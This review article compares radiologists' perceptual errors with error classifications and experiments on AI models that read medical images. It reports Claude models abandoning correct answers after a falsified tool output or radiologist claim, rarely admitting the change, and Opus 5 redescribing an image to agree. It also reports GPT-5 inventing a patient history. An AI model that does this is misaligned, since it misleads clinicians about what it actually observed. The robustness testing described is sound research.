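A reader can report fewer real abnormalities because they have become worse at telling abnormal from normal, or because they have become more reluctant to report anything. A reluctant reader also reports fewer false positives, so counting them distinguishes the two.

In the early studies, which used plain film, adding a nodule to an image made readers miss more real abnormalities but did not change how many false-positive reports they made. In later studies with digital radiographs, readers again missed more abnormalities, but they also made fewer false-positive reports. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work from Berbaum's group in which finding one nodule changed radiologists' willingness to report others but did not make them worse at detecting them. So the original claim, that finding one abnormality makes people worse at seeing the next, did not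 hold up on newer images. Nobody knows why the result changed. Krupinski and colleagues checked whether radiologists had started spending a different amount of time on each image, but that did not seem to explain it.

#### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is that readers stop searching early, which probably accounts for some of the misses but not most. If readers stopped after finding one abnormality, they should spend less time on films with two than on films with one, because they would come across an abnormality sooner. Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent the same time on both. A later study found shorter times on films with two, but it allowed only 30 seconds per film, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the films. Eye tracking in the letter task also showed that people rarely stop right after finding the first target. However, people who search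 for less time after finding the first target miss more, and people who expect a second target search longer.

Another explanation is that the reader uses the first find as a template and keeps looking for similar things. In a simulated baggage-screening task with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed a second target less often when it resembled the first in colour or category, and least often when the two were identical. But they still missed some identical targets, which a template can't explain.

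The explanation with the most laboratory support is that finding one target uses up attention or memory. People miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once found, presumably because they no longer have to keep track of it. They are more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, or if clutter surrounds it, though clutter around a lone target makes no difference. But this evidence comes from people searching simple displays, and Adamo and colleagues say that nobody has explicitly tested the explanation in radiology.

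Eye-tracking studies don't support a single explanation for satisfaction of search either. In one study of chest films that Wu and Wolfe cite, 58% of these misses were decision errors, 35% were recognition errors and very few were search errors. In the letter task, search errors were the largest group at 38%. In some abdominal examinations, too, readers mostly failed to look in the right place. The term probably covers several different failures.

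Remedies have worked poorly, perhaps for that reason. Checklists did not solve the problem, and software that marks suspicious areas made no difference in one study but did in another. Injecting a dye to make abnormalities stand out increased the number of misses. The researchers suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from everything else.

### The gorilla in the lung

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched five chest CTs for lung nodules while Wolfe's laboratory recorded their scrolling. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last CT. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report seeing it.

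This is *inattentional blindness*, in which people fail to notice something plainly visible because their attention is on another task. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white things, and the gorilla was big and dark. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the five images that contained it. Brady reports that 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it, and Wu and Wolfe report that their eyes rested on it for an average of 329 milliseconds. By Kundel's rules, most of the misses were therefore recognition errors and the others were search errors. None of the radiologists seems to have studied the gorilla and decided that it was normal anatomy.

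Radiologists object that gorillas do not occur in lungs, so a reader has no reason to look for one. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) also complain in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* that the researchers asked about the gorilla in three increasingly specific questions without stating which answers counted as noticing it. But the main result has held up with other readers. In an online survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, only 34 (4.9%) reported a gorilla's head hidden in the heart's shadow on a chest radiograph.

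A study by Williams and colleagues is more useful for medicine because it used real diseases. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest CTs for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists (66%) did not report the breast mass, and 15 (30%) did not report the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better. The breast mass was outside the chest wall, where readers would not look for lung nodules, which may be why more of them missed it than the lymph nodes.

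In another experiment, Williams and colleagues told radiologists that the patients in a set of abdominal CTs were either liver donors or kidney donors. The radiologists searched the organ being donated more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities there than in the other organ. Overall, they found only 44% of the abnormalities. So directing attention to one organ does not always cause misses elsewhere. The effect may depend on how narrow the task is, because "look for nodules" leaves out far more than "this patient is giving a kidney".

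### Rare findings

In North America, screening finds breast cancer in about three or four of every 1,000 women, so a radiologist may read 300 normal mammograms for every cancer. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task cited by Brunyé and colleagues, people found about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 70% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more abnormalities when abnormal cases are rare. They had radiologists read a set of cases in the laboratory, where half were abnormal, and slipped the same cases into a clinic's normal workflow, where fewer than 1% of cases were abnormal. The radiologists missed substantially more of the abnormalities in the clinic.

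Since the cases were the same, the images can't explain the difference. But in the clinic, the radiologists had real patients and a day's work to get through, which may account for some of the extra misses. The laboratory task doesn't have this problem, so the two results are more convincing together than separately.

The usual explanation is that people give up sooner when they rarely find anything. The effect may depend on readers' actual experience of how rare the target is, rather than on what they are told. Van De Luecht and Reed found that leading readers to expect many abnormal scans made them take 2.32 seconds longer to decide, but did not directly affect their accuracy.

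This is also a problem when testing radiologists. In many tests, half of the scans are abnormal, which probably makes readers look better at finding disease than they are in a screening clinic.

### Fatigue

Fatigue may be one cause. Manning and colleagues limited each session to 40 minutes to keep fatigue from affecting their results. Adamo and colleagues report that people who do badly on tests of sustained attention also miss more second targets in the letter task. This is at best indirect evidence that fatigue causes misses, because it compares different people rather than the same people when rested and when tired. A direct test would give the same readers equally difficult scans before and after a long day's work.

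In the research that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, interruptions made readers take 8% longer but did not make them less accurate.

### The conditions a test can copy

Researchers classify a miss as a search, recognition or decision error after it has happened, and they need an eye tracker to do it. The other effects depend on conditions that a tester can change without altering the nodule, for both human readers and models.

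| Effect | Condition to vary | With the invented patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction of search | Whether the image shows another abnormality | Show the radiograph with and without the pneumonia |
| Template set by the first find | How similar the two abnormalities are | Replace the pneumonia with a second nodule |
| Used-up attention or memory | Whether the first find stays visible | Erase the pneumonia once the reader has reported it |
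| Inattentional blindness | Whether the task covers the finding | Ask only about pneumonia, or ask for everything abnormal |
| Low prevalence | The share of abnormal scans in the batch | Put the radiograph in a batch that is half abnormal, or in one that is almost all normal |
| Fatigue | How long the reader has been working | Show the radiograph at the start or the end of the day |

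## How do lists of AI errors compare with the radiologists' list?

Radiologists wrote their classifications to find out why a colleague had missed something. People who test AI models have mostly wanted to count mistakes so they can compare models. The testers' lists leave out much of what radiologists record and include some mistakes that radiologists' lists don't.

### Sorting false statements

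Language model researchers often divide hallucinations into *intrinsic* ones, which contradict the input, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something that the input can neither confirm nor refute. Suppose a model receives the invented patient's new radiograph, which shows pneumonia in the right lung and a nodule in the left. Reporting that the right lung is clear would be an intrinsic hallucination, and reporting that the patient has smoked for thirty years would be an extrinsic one.

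Another common way to classify errors by models that describe pictures is by what the false statement is about. In an *object* error, the model names something that is not in the picture, such as a second nodule. In an *attribute* error, it gives a real object the wrong property, such as a diameter of three centimetres instead of one. In a *relation* error, it misplaces one thing relative to another, for example by putting the nodule below the pneumonia instead of above it.

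Both divisions sort false statements, so neither has an obvious place for a statement the model should have made but didn't. This is one reason authors disagree about whether omissions are hallucinations. A report that describes only the pneumonia contains nothing false, so under-reading, the largest of Kim and Mansfield's twelve classes, would not be counted.

Medical lists include these ideas and others. The physicians who annotated *MedVAL-Bench*, a collection of AI-written medical texts, marked fabricated claims, which are additions. They also marked misleading justifications, in which the reasoning is wrong.

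### Six categories for generated reports

Yu and colleagues introduced the list that many later evaluations of generated radiology reports reuse. A rater compares the model's report with a reference report, which a radiologist wrote about the same scan, and counts six kinds of difference:

1. a finding that is not in the reference
2. a finding in the reference that the model left out
3. a finding in the wrong place
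4. a finding with the wrong severity
5. a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference
6. a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the sixth category, omitted comparisons, with a reference report in which fluid in the lungs has markedly improved since the previous imaging study. A model makes this error if it mentions the fluid but not the improvement.

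All six categories measure discrepancies from a reference report, so they are only as reliable as that report. If a model finds the nodule on the hypothetical patient's film from last year, a rater who follows the rules must count it as a false finding, because the radiologist reported that the lungs were clear.

The well-known *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* accompanies the list. It contains 50 chest radiograph studies with four candidate reports each, or 200 pairs of reports. Six board-certified radiologists counted the errors in each category and marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant.

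Yu and colleagues wanted these counts to test automatic scores. According to the review *Faithful AI in Medicine*, two common scores did not match the radiologists' judgments: BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and a score that compares 14 clinical observations. Two other scores did better, and a weighted combination called RadCliQ did best.

*ReEvalMed* (2025) explains that each candidate report in ReXVal is an existing report, retrieved by an automatic measure of its similarity to the reference. No model wrote a report from the patient's scan. A retrieved report can easily mention an earlier scan that this patient never had. ReXVal therefore shows how radiologists mark errors, but it is poor evidence of which errors today's models make.

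Radiologists also differ from one another. In *ReEvalMed*, the correlations between six radiologists' error counts range from slightly below zero to 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Low correlations are partly unavoidable when an error is rare, because a few stray marks then make up most of the data. But anyone who trains or tests a model on these counts should expect a lot of noise.

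Some later teams have shortened the list and others have lengthened it. *Patient-specific multimodal learning with multi-view contrastive alignment for chest X-ray report generation* keeps only the first four categories in its evaluation, so a false comparison has no category of its own. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) describes RadEvalX, a set of 100 pairs of reports that uses eight categories, two of them about uncertainty.

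*RadMatch* (2026) has separate classes for errors of certainty, measurement and characterization. Of the 1,582 errors that four radiologists logged in its test reports, 57% were hallucinations, 14% were certainty errors and 9% were omissions. Those shares don't measure how often models make each mistake, because the researchers had planted the errors.

### RadLE's adaptation of the radiologists' classes

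None of the six categories comes from research on why people miss things. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) made the most direct link to that research in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. They adapted Kim and Mansfield's classes and a later review of bias in radiology to AI models' *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes before its answer.

Their test, published in September 2025, has 50 difficult cases, each with one diagnosis that a specialist can make from the image alone. Models received no medical history or earlier scans. They were prompted to give the single most specific diagnosis, on one line, without explanation.

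Because of this set-up, Datta and colleagues left out errors of technique, complications of procedures, errors that depend on the patient's history, and failures of communication between doctors. They also left out satisfaction of report, because a model that never sees an earlier report cannot repeat its mistakes. The remaining classes fall into perceptual, interpretive and communication errors, with four biases as "modifiers" that may help to explain them. All the examples come from GPT-5.

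| Class or bias | What GPT-5 did |
| --- | --- |
| Under-detection | Missed a ureterocele, a ballooning of the tube from the kidney where it enters the bladder |
| Over-detection | Reported many cysts in both kidneys on the same image, although the kidneys were normal |
| Mislocalization | Saw a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it in the right upper chamber of the heart |
| Misinterpretation | Saw that the collarbone was raised, then diagnosed a dislocated shoulder instead of a separated collarbone joint |
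| Premature closure | Settled on damage to the brainstem in a patient with a rare developmental disorder, adding "no further explanations needed" |
| Findings-summary discordance | Described over-inflated lungs, then called the radiograph normal |
| Confirmation or anchoring bias | Started from a displaced hip, noticed signs of a malformed thigh bone, and went back to the hip |
| Availability bias | Diagnosed several rare chest conditions as common ones such as pneumonia |
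| Inattentional bias | Concentrated on a flaw in the image of the spleen and neglected signs of disease in the liver and gullet |
| Framing effect | Found two abnormal fusions between bones of the foot but named only one |

The test itself may have caused the error in the last example. Datta and colleagues think GPT-5 dropped the second fusion because the prompt required a single diagnosis. The model had mentioned both fusions in its trace, but the answer alone would look like satisfaction of search.

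The list is useful as a set of definitions, but Datta and colleagues do not count the errors in each class. They call perceptual errors prevalent, especially under-detection, and describe the biases as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the team has announced a further error taxonomy for RadLE 2.0, a larger successor, but the taxonomy does not seem to have appeared yet.

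#### What a trace can prove

A reasoning trace is more text from the same model that wrote the final answer, and it need not show what led to that answer. It can seem to supply what an old radiology report lacks because it may mention a nodule that the answer leaves out.

One of the RadLE cases is a CT scan of a Spigelian hernia, an uncommon hernia through the side of the abdominal wall. The five models gave five different diagnoses, none of them correct. GPT-5's trace includes a history of intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into another, and Crohn's disease, but the prompt contained no patient history. GPT-5 may have invented these details or carried them over from another case, since it had considered both diagnoses for a scan of appendicitis. RadLE's list has no class for a made-up history, although a radiologist would find such an error alarming.

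#### The scores, as history

Board-certified radiologists scored 83% on the 50 cases and trainees scored 45%. GPT-5 led the models with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), OpenAI's o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). Two months later the same team tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

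The trainees' 45% is hard to reconcile with the original paper's other figures for them, which are 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs. Weighted by number of cases, these average 56%. If 56% is right, Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the trainees in November 2025. Models have improved since then, and the most accurate ones come close to radiologists on RadLE 2.0. GPT-5's mistakes are therefore best used as examples of the classes, not as a description of current models.

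### Do models mostly fail to see or fail to reason?

Two other teams did count. Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, built Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks based on 120 neurology cases with brain scans and clinical notes. Two neurologists then sorted 100 randomly chosen wrong answers from AI models:

- 51% were reasoning failures, in which the model described the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.
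- 27% were perceptual failures, such as a missed lesion.
- 13% were visual hallucinations, meaning fabricated findings.
- 9% were gaps in medical knowledge.

The paper names a fifth class, grounding error, but gives no count for it. The two neurologists agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Having few, broad classes probably helped.

Jing and colleagues conclude that models are limited more by reasoning than by perception. That would make them unlike radiologists, whose errors are usually estimated to be mostly perceptual. But the test's design favours this result. The researchers excluded easy cases, and even senior physicians got only 40% of the simplest tasks right. Roughly a quarter of the cases came from collections on Alzheimer's disease, where the difficulty is often in judging how far a decline has gone rather than spotting a lesion. The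 neurologists also examined only wrong answers, so they didn't count findings that the model missed while still answering correctly.

*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors much more finely, into four families of five subtypes each. It applies this list to the answers that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, gave to 5,000 medical questions. Before any extra training, 41% of the classified errors were visual misreadings, 37% reasoning errors, 16% errors in choosing between possible diagnoses, and 6% gaps in knowledge.

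MedEvo's figures are surprisingly close to the neurologists' figures for Neural-MedBench. Counting Neural-MedBench's hallucinations as perceptual failures, errors of seeing make up 40% of its total, compared with 41% in MedEvo. Errors of judgment make up 51% in one and 52% in the other. Some of this similarity must be luck, since the tasks, models and raters were all different, and fewer than a third of MedEvo's questions were about radiology. The rest included questions about heart tracings and photographs of skin.

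Taylor and colleagues' collection of errors on children's scans has a similar mix, while Kim and Mansfield's consists mostly of missed findings. The mix of errors in these models is therefore within the range that radiologists report for their own errors, and how the cases were chosen may affect the mix as much as who read them.

Under MedEvo's subtypes, missed findings made up 9% of the model's classified errors and invented findings 8%. Kim and Mansfield's delayed diagnoses cannot be used to compare missed and invented findings.

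But the subtype labels may be unreliable. An AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigned them, and each of the five visual subtypes made up between 7% and 9% of all errors. Real mistakes are seldom spread so evenly, so the auditor may have had trouble telling similar subtypes apart.

#### A list made for repair

Wang and colleagues wrote their list for training models, so they pair each family of errors with a remedy. When the model answers wrongly, the auditor finds the first mistake that mattered and gives a hint without revealing the answer. If the model misread the image, the hint is to look again at part of it. If the model made a reasoning error, the hint is to reconnect the evidence to the conclusion. The model then continues from its last sound step, and the repaired text becomes a training example if it passes several checks.

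After three rounds, errors in the first three families had fallen by 25–28%, but gaps in knowledge had fallen by only 11%. Average accuracy on seven separate benchmarks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%.

The list also separates failing to detect a finding from failing to use it. The auditor records a *missed finding* if the finding never appears in the model's output, and *omitted evidence* if it appears but is then left unused. Researchers needed eye trackers to make a similar distinction in radiologists, whereas this rule assumes that the model's output accurately shows what the model detected.

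One published example shows the danger. A model was asked what had caused the shadows in the lower lungs of a man recovering from surgery. It first wrote that it saw no convincing shadows and no clear blunting of the angles at the base of the lungs. After the hint to check again for blunted angles and a curved edge of fluid, it reported both signs on both sides and chose fluid around the lungs as its answer. The text cannot show whether the model found the signs in the image or took them from the hint.

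### Where the lists fail to match

The table compares four of the lists. "None" means that a list has no specific class for the mistake, though a rater could often force it into another class.

| Mistake | Kim and Mansfield | Six categories | RadLE version 1 | MedEvo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out a visible finding | Under-reading | Omitted finding | Under-detection | Missed finding |
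| Reports a finding that is not there | Complacency, loosely | False finding | Over-detection | Invented finding |
| Gives the wrong place or side | None | Wrong location | Mislocalization | Anatomy or laterality error |
| Gives a finding the wrong cause | Faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge | None | Misinterpretation, premature closure | Several subtypes |
| Gives the wrong severity | None | Wrong severity | None | None |
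| Misses a second finding after the first | Satisfaction of search | None | None | None |
| Repeats an old report's mistake | Satisfaction of report | None | None | None |
| Misses a finding outside the area of interest | Location | None | Inattentional bias, loosely | None |
| Ignores an earlier scan | Prior examination | Omitted comparison, in part | None | None |
| Invents an earlier scan | None | False comparison | None | None |
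| Contradicts itself | None | None | Findings-summary discordance | Omitted evidence, in part |
| Repeats itself | None | None | None | None |

#### Human classes that disappear

A rater using the six categories sees only the text of the two reports, and so records satisfaction of search, satisfaction of report and a miss at the edge of the image all as omitted findings.

Someone could still recover part of the information by recording whether each image shows another abnormality, whether the model received an earlier report that left the finding out, and how close the finding is to the edge of the image. These records would show whether a model misses more nodules when the patient also has pneumonia, though they would not prove why it missed a particular nodule.

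The lack of a class for naming the wrong cause matters more for everyday scoring. Errors of judgment make up about half of the model errors in the two counts above, but severity is the only one of the six categories that comes close to covering them. *RadMatch*'s characterization class may fill some of this gap.

#### Model errors without a human class

Kim and Mansfield's list has a class for failing to look at an earlier scan, but none for describing an earlier scan that does not exist. A radiologist is unlikely to make that second error. But a model trained on hospital reports, many of which refer to earlier scans, can write "compared with the previous study" when given only a single image.

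The fifth of the six categories should catch this, but it misses guesses that happen to be correct. Suppose a model receives only the invented patient's new radiograph and writes that the nodule was already there a year ago. The rater finds nothing wrong because the reference contains the same comparison, even though the model never saw the earlier film.

Kim and Mansfield's list doesn't include self-contradiction or repetition either. *ReXErr-V1*, a set of chest radiograph reports with planted errors, classifies both as errors typical of AI models.

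That is a little unfair to the models on self-contradiction, because radiologists contradict themselves too, and other lists allow for it. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, a study of error-checking in real reports, has a class for contradictions between the description and the impression, such as a clear fracture line followed by "no evidence of fracture". It also has classes for the wrong side of the body and for slips such as typing errors. But its classes cover only mistakes that a checker can find in the text, so they don't include a nodule missing from the whole report.

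Kim and Mansfield collected delayed diagnoses and the AI study collected wording errors, so their lists hardly overlap. Anyone checking a model's reports needs error classes from both.

### Four wrong reports on one patient

Each report below describes the invented patient's pneumonia correctly and contains one mistake:

- **Report A** leaves out the nodule.
- **Report B** calls the nodule an old scar.
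- **Report C** describes the nodule in the findings, but its impression is that the left lung is clear.
- **Report D** adds that the pneumonia has shrunk since a scan last week, although nobody scanned the patient last week.

| List | A: no nodule | B: old scar | C: contradiction | D: invented scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and Mansfield | Under-reading, and up to five more classes | Lack of knowledge or faulty reasoning | None, though poor communication is close | None |
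| Intrinsic or extrinsic | None | Intrinsic, arguably | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Six categories | Omitted finding | None, though a false finding plus an omitted one is close | Omitted finding, if the rater goes by the impression | False comparison |
| RadLE version 1 | Under-detection | Misinterpretation | Findings-summary discordance | None |
| Neural-MedBench | Perceptual failure | Reasoning failure or knowledge gap | Reasoning failure | Visual hallucination, loosely |
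| MedEvo | Missed finding | A knowledge, reasoning or diagnosis subtype | Omitted evidence | None |

Report A causes the least trouble. Every list that recognizes omissions has a class for it, and the labels mean nearly the same thing.

Report D shows how much a list of errors depends on the input the model was given. RadLE gave models one image per case and asked only for a diagnosis, so comparisons with earlier scans rarely came up. MedEvo has no error class for invented scans, but its checks on repaired answers reject any that add history or findings absent from the input.

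How Report C is classified under the six categories depends on which part of it the rater reads. A rater who reads only the impression finds the nodule missing, while one who reads only the findings sees no mistake.

Report B is the most awkward to score. A strict rater using the six categories could count two errors in it, a scar that is not there and a missing nodule, but only one in Report A. Report B, which describes the nodule as a scar, would then score worse than Report A, which doesn't mention it, even though a doctor who reads about a scar at the top of the left lung at least knows where to look.

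## Do models miss findings for the same reasons as people?

If a radiologist and a model each report the invented patient's pneumonia but omit the nodule, they have made the same class of error. Knowing whether the same conditions led to both errors would help researchers predict a model's misses and decide whether to borrow a remedy from radiology. They can study this much as they did with radiologists, by changing one condition, leaving the finding unchanged and counting the extra misses.

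### A narrow request

Inattentional blindness is the easiest human effect to copy, because a tester only has to change the request. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compared what models report when asked for everything important with what they report when asked about one thing. Let R_open be 1 if a model mentions a dangerous finding under the open instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and let R_task be the same for a narrow instruction. The *inattentional gap* for one case is

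R_open − R_task

Shin estimates the gap only from cases where R_open is 1. A model that leaves out the finding even when asked for everything may be unable to recognize it.

The first experiment used written descriptions instead of images. Shin combined eight descriptions of a lung nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung, to make 64 scenarios. Four models read each scenario under each of three instructions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model reported the dangerous finding.

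| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The request for a work-up matters most, because a doctor might well make it. GPT-4o left out the dangerous finding in 92% of its answers to that request. The text it received stated the finding outright, so a failure to detect the finding in an image can't explain the omissions.

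The scoring probably exaggerated the effect a little, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the work-up requests three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers, the two OpenAI models reported the finding in 19–20% of scenarios, but completed the work-up about nine times in ten.

A second experiment more closely resembled the one with the gorilla in the lung. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto the left or right of 12 chest images, making 48 test images. When asked to count the pairs of ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while Haiku and Sonnet mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the four models mentioned it in 79–96% of cases. Given this second instruction, GPT-4o also reported an object on 36% of images that had none, so some of its correct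 answers may have been lucky. Two of the 12 original images were not radiographs and two pairs were duplicates, but removing them did not change the direction of the results.

In a third experiment, Shin varied the number of questions about the nodule. If questions used up a limited supply of attention, more questions should have caused more omissions. A single question was enough to make the models omit the dangerous finding from nearly every answer. But as the number of questions rose from one to three, Haiku went from reporting the finding 0% of the time to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Over the same range, the models' average answer grew from 189 characters to 1,046. Shin concludes that the breadth of the answer matters more than the load on attention, because a narrow question produces a short answer about the nodule that omits everything else.

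#### Is the model only following instructions?

Shin argues that instructions cause people to miss things too, in reply to the objection that the models only did as they were told. In the original gorilla experiment, people missed a person in a gorilla suit because they had been told to count basketball passes. In another study that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

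This reply establishes that people and models share a condition, but not that they fail in the same way. The researchers who hid a gorilla in a chest CT asked the radiologists about it afterwards, which gave some evidence that they had not noticed it. Shin did not ask the models a similar question, and their answers would have been hard to interpret because a model that still has the image in its input can process it again, whereas a radiologist answers from memory. Shin also attributes the misses to how the instruction shapes the report, not to a human-like limit on perception.

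The objection seems right about "report only the nodule", since a person given that order might also leave out other findings. It is much weaker for the work-up request, which doesn't rule out mentioning a collapsed lung, and most doctors would want to hear about one.

Shin gave 24 of the scenarios to three flagship models, and only one usually reported the dangerous finding when the request was narrow. GPT-5 left it out of every valid answer to a narrow request, although only nine pairs of answers were usable for the work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83–96%, and still in 96% when it was told not to mention any other finding and that doing so would count as failure. The effect therefore seems to depend on how a company trains its models. Among radiologists, by contrast, experience did not protect against missing a breast mass while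 searching for nodules.

Shin also tried adding a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received GPT-4o mini's narrow reports and the original descriptions, with an open-ended instruction to flag anything critical that was missing. GPT-4o mini alone had reported none of the 24 dangerous findings, and Sonnet restored all of them. On 24 matched scenarios without a dangerous finding, Sonnet raised three false alarms but never invented an acute finding. However, it only had to compare two texts, which is easier than finding an omitted nodule on a radiograph.

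All of this evidence comes from artificial cases. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, though both were also being tested, and no radiologist scored them. In a small pilot on real radiographs, one model reported an enlarged heart when asked an open question but omitted it when asked to count ribs. The judges disagreed too often to give a reliable rate. Newer models have since been released, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

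### A false statement from somebody else

In satisfaction of report, a radiologist repeats a mistake from an earlier report. The closest test on models is in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026). The researchers gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a false finding. The finding came either from an image-analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

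| Model | Cases right at first | Gave up the right answer after the tool's claim | Gave it up after the radiologist's claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

The results don't establish that the stronger models trust radiologists more than software, because the two claims differed in more than their source. The model always saw the radiologist's claim, as ordinary text, but it saw the tool's claim only if it called the tool, and then as formatted data. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it was scored as resisting a claim it never received. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it mostly disregarded the tool. The models may also have responded to the radiologist's claim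 simply as disagreement from the user. Roy and colleagues propose separating these explanations by sending a radiologist's claim through the tool and a machine's claim as plain text.

People also follow wrong advice. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

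So a wrong second opinion seems to affect both people and models. But the audit is not quite a test of satisfaction of report, in which the old report influences the reader's search of the image, because the Claude models had already given the right answer before they abandoned it. They also rarely said that they had changed their answers. On one radiograph, Opus 5 first described a diaphragm with a normal dome shape. After the false claim, it described the loss of that dome and noted its agreement with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second answer would think the model had looked carefully at the image.

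A more realistic source of bad advice is software that retrieves old reports on similar patients to help a model write a new one. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this on 100 chest radiograph studies with LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model. To estimate how often reports overlap by coincidence, they compared reports the model wrote from the image alone with old reports it had not received, and found an overlap rate of 0.18. When the model received the old reports, the rates were four to five times as high. For 24 of 28 normal radiographs, the software retrieved at least one abnormal report, because it matched images mainly on anatomy and how the picture was taken. The influence of the old reports resembles satisfaction of report, except that the old report belongs to another patient and the likely result is an overcall.

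### A second abnormality

No published experiment seems to have tested whether report-writing models are more likely to miss one abnormality, such as a nodule, when another, such as pneumonia, is present. Berbaum's group tested this in radiologists by comparing detection of the same abnormality with and without another one on the film. Dayanandan and Lall (2025) write in *Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* that deep learning models typically do not overlook further conditions after identifying one, but they did not test this.

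The closest experiment on scans found the opposite of satisfaction of search. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add one disease at a time to normal chest radiographs, and ran four models that estimate the probability of each of several diseases. Adding one disease changed the scores for all the others, mostly upwards, so the models apparently treated signs of one disease as evidence of the others too. For example, when the generator added a lung mass, the scores that one model, Ark+, gave to other diseases rose by 20–58 percentile points.

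Some of that rise may have been correct. Radiologists who checked the edited images found an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of those meant to show each of the other diseases. Because the experiment began with normal radiographs rather than ones with real abnormalities, it could test for overcalls but not for misses.

Cooke and colleagues then trained their own model on real and edited radiographs. It mostly stopped overcalling, but it now tended to underrate a disease when another was present. This error resembles satisfaction of search, but it came from the training data. Each edited image had only one added disease, so the model had learned to treat one disease as evidence against the others. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several diseases to the same image.

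Counting letters is a cleaner test of satisfaction of search than reading radiographs, but a less relevant one. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested two models on counting the Ts in displays that contained one to four Ts among many Ls. A searcher prone to satisfaction of search should undercount. GPT-5.5 gave the exact number in 99.3% of displays and Claude Opus 4.8 in 96.7%, with no tendency to undercount. Both wrote more intermediate reasoning as the number of targets grew, so extra targets increased computation but did not reduce accuracy. However, unlike a request to report on a radiograph, the question "how many?" suggests that there may be several targets, and people also search for longer when they expect a second one.

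*HalluCXR*, the benchmark for chest radiographs, offers weak evidence. GPT-5.1 made at least one mistake in 79% of its answers about radiographs with one finding, 76% with two or three, and 70% with four or more, so faulty answers did not become more common as findings increased. However, these rates combine missed and invented findings, and a model has fewer chances to invent a finding when more are present. The rates could therefore fall even if the model missed more findings.

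### Answers that do not depend on the image

Models can answer questions about a radiograph without using the image, whereas even a careless radiologist usually looks at a film before reporting on it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. Five took an image and a question, two took only the question, and one took only the image.

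The researchers kept each question the same but replaced the radiograph with one from another patient, for whom the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer after a same-answer swap and change every one after an opposite-answer swap. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 26% after same-answer swaps and 48% after opposite-answer swaps. The difference of about 23 percentage points shows that the model used the image, but it also kept about half of its answers when the swap had made them wrong.

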